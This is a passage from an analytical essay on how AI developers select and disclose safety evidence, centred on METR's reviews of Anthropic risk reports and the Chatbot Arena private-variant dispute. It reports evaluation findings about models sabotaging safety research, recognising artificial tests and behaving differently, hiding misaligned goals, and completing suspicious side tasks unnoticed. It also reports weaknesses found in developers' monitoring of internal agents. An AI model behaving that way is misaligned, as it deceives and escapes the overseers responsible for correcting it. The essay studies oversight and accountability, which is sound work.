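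Some of this criticism is now out of date. Stein-Perlman complained that nothing held companies to account for the quality of their evaluations. California now requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports give an overall rating for each threat and the reasoning behind it. But neither state law requires a developer to say in advance which results would change its conclusion.

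Developers can also disclose a bad result in full and still play it down. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card included tests by the UK's AI institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling the risk of self-harm.

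Simula wrote that Anthropic reported these changes "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and considered this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Whether the headline was too reassuring is a matter of judgement, and the full card did include the results. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with others, and about contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training.

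Comparing successive reports can reveal some omissions that readers would miss in a single report. Simula noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, an omission visible only because earlier cards had included them. Stein-Perlman had found a similar case. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores on one set of biology tests had become too high for the tests to rule out dangerous abilities any longer. In the Claude 4 report, it said that its models were below the threshold on these tests and didn't repeat the warning.

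This method works only if the developer once published the detail. It also can't show why the detail disappeared, and a developer may have good reasons to retire an old test. Still, requiring developers to explain any test they drop from one report to the next would add little work, and outsiders could enforce the rule without access to private records.

### Private model variants on a public leaderboard

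In one case, outsiders counted AI results that developers had not published. The case concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models on capability rather than safety. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

Developers could enter several private variants of a model, see how each one scored and release only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of these contests from January to March 2025 and worked out which company had made each anonymous model. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that can read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Outsiders could count these variants only because the companies tested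 them on someone else's website rather than on their own computers.

Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the variant with the highest score inflates that score. Voting involves some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average.

To see this in practice, they entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

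LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also says it helped Cohere test nine models before release. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, and the paper acknowledges that the company competes on the leaderboard.

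The main dispute is about the size of the effect. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that this gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It calculates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies' scores overlap, so the difference could easily be chance.

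That last point doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. With margins of that size, the best score among 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points too high on average. But LMArena is right that fresh votes on the released model would gradually remove this error. Any lasting advantage would come from real differences between the variants, at least in how much voters like them.

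A score in a system card is not corrected in this way, so if a developer tests several variants or repeats a test and publishes the most reassuring result, the luck in that result remains. The leaderboard is therefore probably better protected than most safety reports, even though its private testing attracted more criticism.

The operators also stressed that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases, not simply the highest score from testing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing. A developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how good its models usually are.

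Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. This is a rare example of an AI reporting rule that depends on how many results a developer left unpublished. However, readers can't tell from the label whether the developer tested 11 variants or 43. In the experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, a similarly vague notice that some results were missing had little effect on what people believed.

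## What reviewers concluded after seeing evidence withheld from the public

A few outside reviewers have seen a developer's private evidence and published their opinion of its safety report. Most of these reviews are by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and most concern Anthropic. AI evaluations have no equivalent of the FDA's trial records, but these reviews allow a rough comparison between the developer's public conclusion and an expert's conclusion from a fuller record.

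METR sees only what the developer shows it. Anthropic also agreed to these reviews, and a developer with more to hide might not have. METR's staff are specialists who study a report closely, so a change in their opinion shows only that the missing evidence mattered to an expert, not how much ordinary readers trusted the public version.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", defining sabotage as actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication. In the end, METR reworded one minor point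 to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. Of the 15 claims it assessed, it agreed with nine and mostly agreed with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR judged the information sufficient for every claim where it rated this, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. Its main worry was that the model might recognize artificial tests and behave differently in them, which Anthropic had not analysed in depth. An attentive outsider could have raised the same objection using the public report.

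The public version had five redacted passages. Anthropic said it had removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted passages had much influence on METR's conclusions.

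Anthropic's private answers had more effect, leading METR to withdraw three minor objections and downgrade a significant one. In one case, Anthropic had written that it drew out too little of the model's ability on a test to trust the result, but had not published the score. It told METR privately that the score was low, and METR dropped its complaint. The downgraded objection concerned a scan for training tasks that rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks but that staff had done a basic check of those.

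Other private information made METR less confident. Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Details of changes in training and METR's own measurements also persuaded it that the previous model's good behaviour was only weak evidence about the new one.

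On balance, the missing information about Opus 4.6 was probably reassuring. A reader who assumed every gap in the report hid bad news would have been too pessimistic. Because METR chose the questions, the answers are less likely to have been selected to look good than details Anthropic volunteered, but Anthropic still decided what to include in each answer.

Anthropic also revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version of the review. METR (2026) still recommends reading the first version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who saw only the revised report and the second review would underestimate how much the original report had left out.

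### A survey with no positive answers

A staff survey was one of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But METR pointed out that the model's system card gave a fuller account. Three participants had first said this was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

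Some of the five may have misunderstood the question. But following up only with people who gave a worrying answer can only lower the number of worrying answers, just as rerunning only failed tests can only raise the pass rate. METR also suspected that the follow-up had pressured staff to change their minds. The information was public in the system card, but someone who read only the risk report would have seen "0 of 16" without learning that the first count was five.

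METR returned to the survey in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic provided a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from its internal tracking of research speed, and the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR could also use what it had learned in March.

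METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk anyway, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

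METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's private evidence doesn't appear to have been decisive.

The May review comes closer than the others to identifying over-trust, which is trusting a report more than it justifies, even if its conclusion is right. By METR's standard, a reader who accepted the "very low" rating based on the report alone trusted it too much, even though METR also ended up accepting the rating. Readers would not have learned this from a headline such as "outside evaluator agrees with Anthropic."

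### Withheld examples in the August report

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

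METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have reached the same rating as METR while placing too much confidence in the monitoring. This mistake would become more serious as models improve, because a limit on their capabilities may disappear, and safety would then depend more on monitoring.

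Anthropic may not be the only company with such weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on an exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

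### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the August report, Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research. The public version described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

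According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the indicators Anthropic tracks. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" fits 1.1 as well as 1.97. Anthropic's statement did not distinguish between these possibilities, much as the developer in the release example gives the same "clear" result to safe models and some unsafe ones.

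METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers of the public wording would have had little reason to suspect that the models were so close to that threshold. The private evidence did not change the overall risk rating, but it did affect whether the early warning should already have been triggered.

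### The November assessment of research speed

On the same day, METR published a separate study of the speed of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

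METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Brinsa attributes the central judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the study, which suggests that they weren't unanimous.

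Some of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

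METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

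Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of the changes that improved Anthropic's training. But outsiders would need the same details to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI, so Anthropic couldn't easily separate the dangerous or valuable content from the evidence for the conclusion. The redacted evidence wouldn't have settled that question, though, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

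METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models' capabilities and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to keep the figure private, so readers can't infer that it was embarrassing. But without METR's disclosure, outsiders wouldn't have known that a check had been dropped.

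### What a redaction statement tells a reader

METR begins several of these documents with a short statement about redactions. These statements are a practical example of how to disclose selection, because they describe what the developer removed, or how much it mattered, without revealing the contents. METR said in the October statement that Anthropic had removed nothing from the review, and in the November statement that it had removed most of the best evidence.

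METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a third kind of statement, that except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The report is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed to the public but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a repost of METR's announcement.

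A reader who trusts METR can infer from this that the public evidence supports roughly the conclusions METR reached, and that METR did not think the redacted material was important to those conclusions. The redacted material was not necessarily harmless or small, and it might matter a great deal to someone with a different question, such as a customer choosing between two of the companies.

In the ten-evaluation example, a "yes" from an honest reviewer could raise a sophisticated reader's belief that the model is safe from 0.50 to 0.85. The reader starts at 0.50 if the developer discloses that its three passes are the best three results of ten. The reviewer then sees all ten results and publishes only whether she thinks the model is more likely to be safe than unsafe. She answers yes if it passed at least eight, which a safe model does 93% of the time and an unsafe one 17% of the time.

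If the reader then accepts every model that gets a yes and refuses the rest, she decides correctly 88% of the time, as often as if she had seen all ten results herself. However, a yes can mean eight passes, which justify a belief of 0.62, or ten, which justify 0.98. A hospital that needs to be 90% sure can't tell which it is. METR's longer reviews are more useful than a yes because they include its remaining doubts and the reasons for its conclusions.

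Redaction statements cover what the developer removed from the review, and sometimes from its own report, but not evidence it never showed the reviewer. In March, METR assessed the five marked redactions but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information it had shared only in private correspondence. METR also didn't say how many evaluations Anthropic had run but left out. An unmarked omission is harder to notice than a redacted passage, and a reader who sees "no redactions" could easily forget that evidence may still be missing.

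A reviewer's request for records can still uncover omissions, even if the reviewer doesn't find them herself. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth security incident, apparently with no intention of hiding it. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while collecting material to share with METR.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had a more basic problem. They didn't know whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model. A weak argument is much more worrying if the release depended on it. METR didn't face this uncertainty with Anthropic's risk reports, which contain the company's own ratings, and it could ask about unclear passages.

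METR's experience with the staff survey supports the DeepMind reviewers' concern about confirmation bias. Anthropic presented the answers more favourably than the data justified, whether or not anyone meant to. METR discovered this by comparing the report with the system card and the details of the follow-up. A reviewer therefore needs the original data as well as the developer's summary. She also needs to know what decision the report supports, and she needs someone at the company who will answer questions.

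### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since given METR more access. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company host a team of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did.

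Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also provided company hardware and office space. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic will have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. It had held a veto over the March and October reviews.

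If a developer can veto publication, the published reviews may be a biased selection, because readers never see the blocked ones. The March arrangement partly guarded against this by letting METR publicly disclose throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. Registering a drug trial before anyone knows the result is a similar safeguard. Removing the veto is a stronger protection, but the November assessment shows how much a developer can still withhold through redactions alone.

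Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. It quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises questions about independence.

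METR's disclosures contradict part of this criticism and confirm another part. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and free use of models.

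The ten-evaluation example can also show what readers would lose if the reviewer were not independent. Suppose that, with some probability, she would endorse the developer's conclusion whatever the evidence, and that she otherwise reports honestly.

| Chance that the reviewer would agree regardless | Reader's belief that the model is safe after the reviewer agrees |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
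| 50% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five of its reviews since 2025, beginning with a pilot on the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. For that pilot, METR (2025) obtained private evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. We would expect this record from an honest reviewer if the risks were low, but also from a reviewer that always agreed.

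METR's criticisms are better evidence of its independence. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone, and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer that simply endorsed its host would be unlikely to write either. These criticisms make the bottom row of the table unlikely, but they don't help distinguish between the other rows. None of the five reviews has yet tested whether METR would publicly reject an overall rating, or whether Anthropic would keep giving it access if it did.
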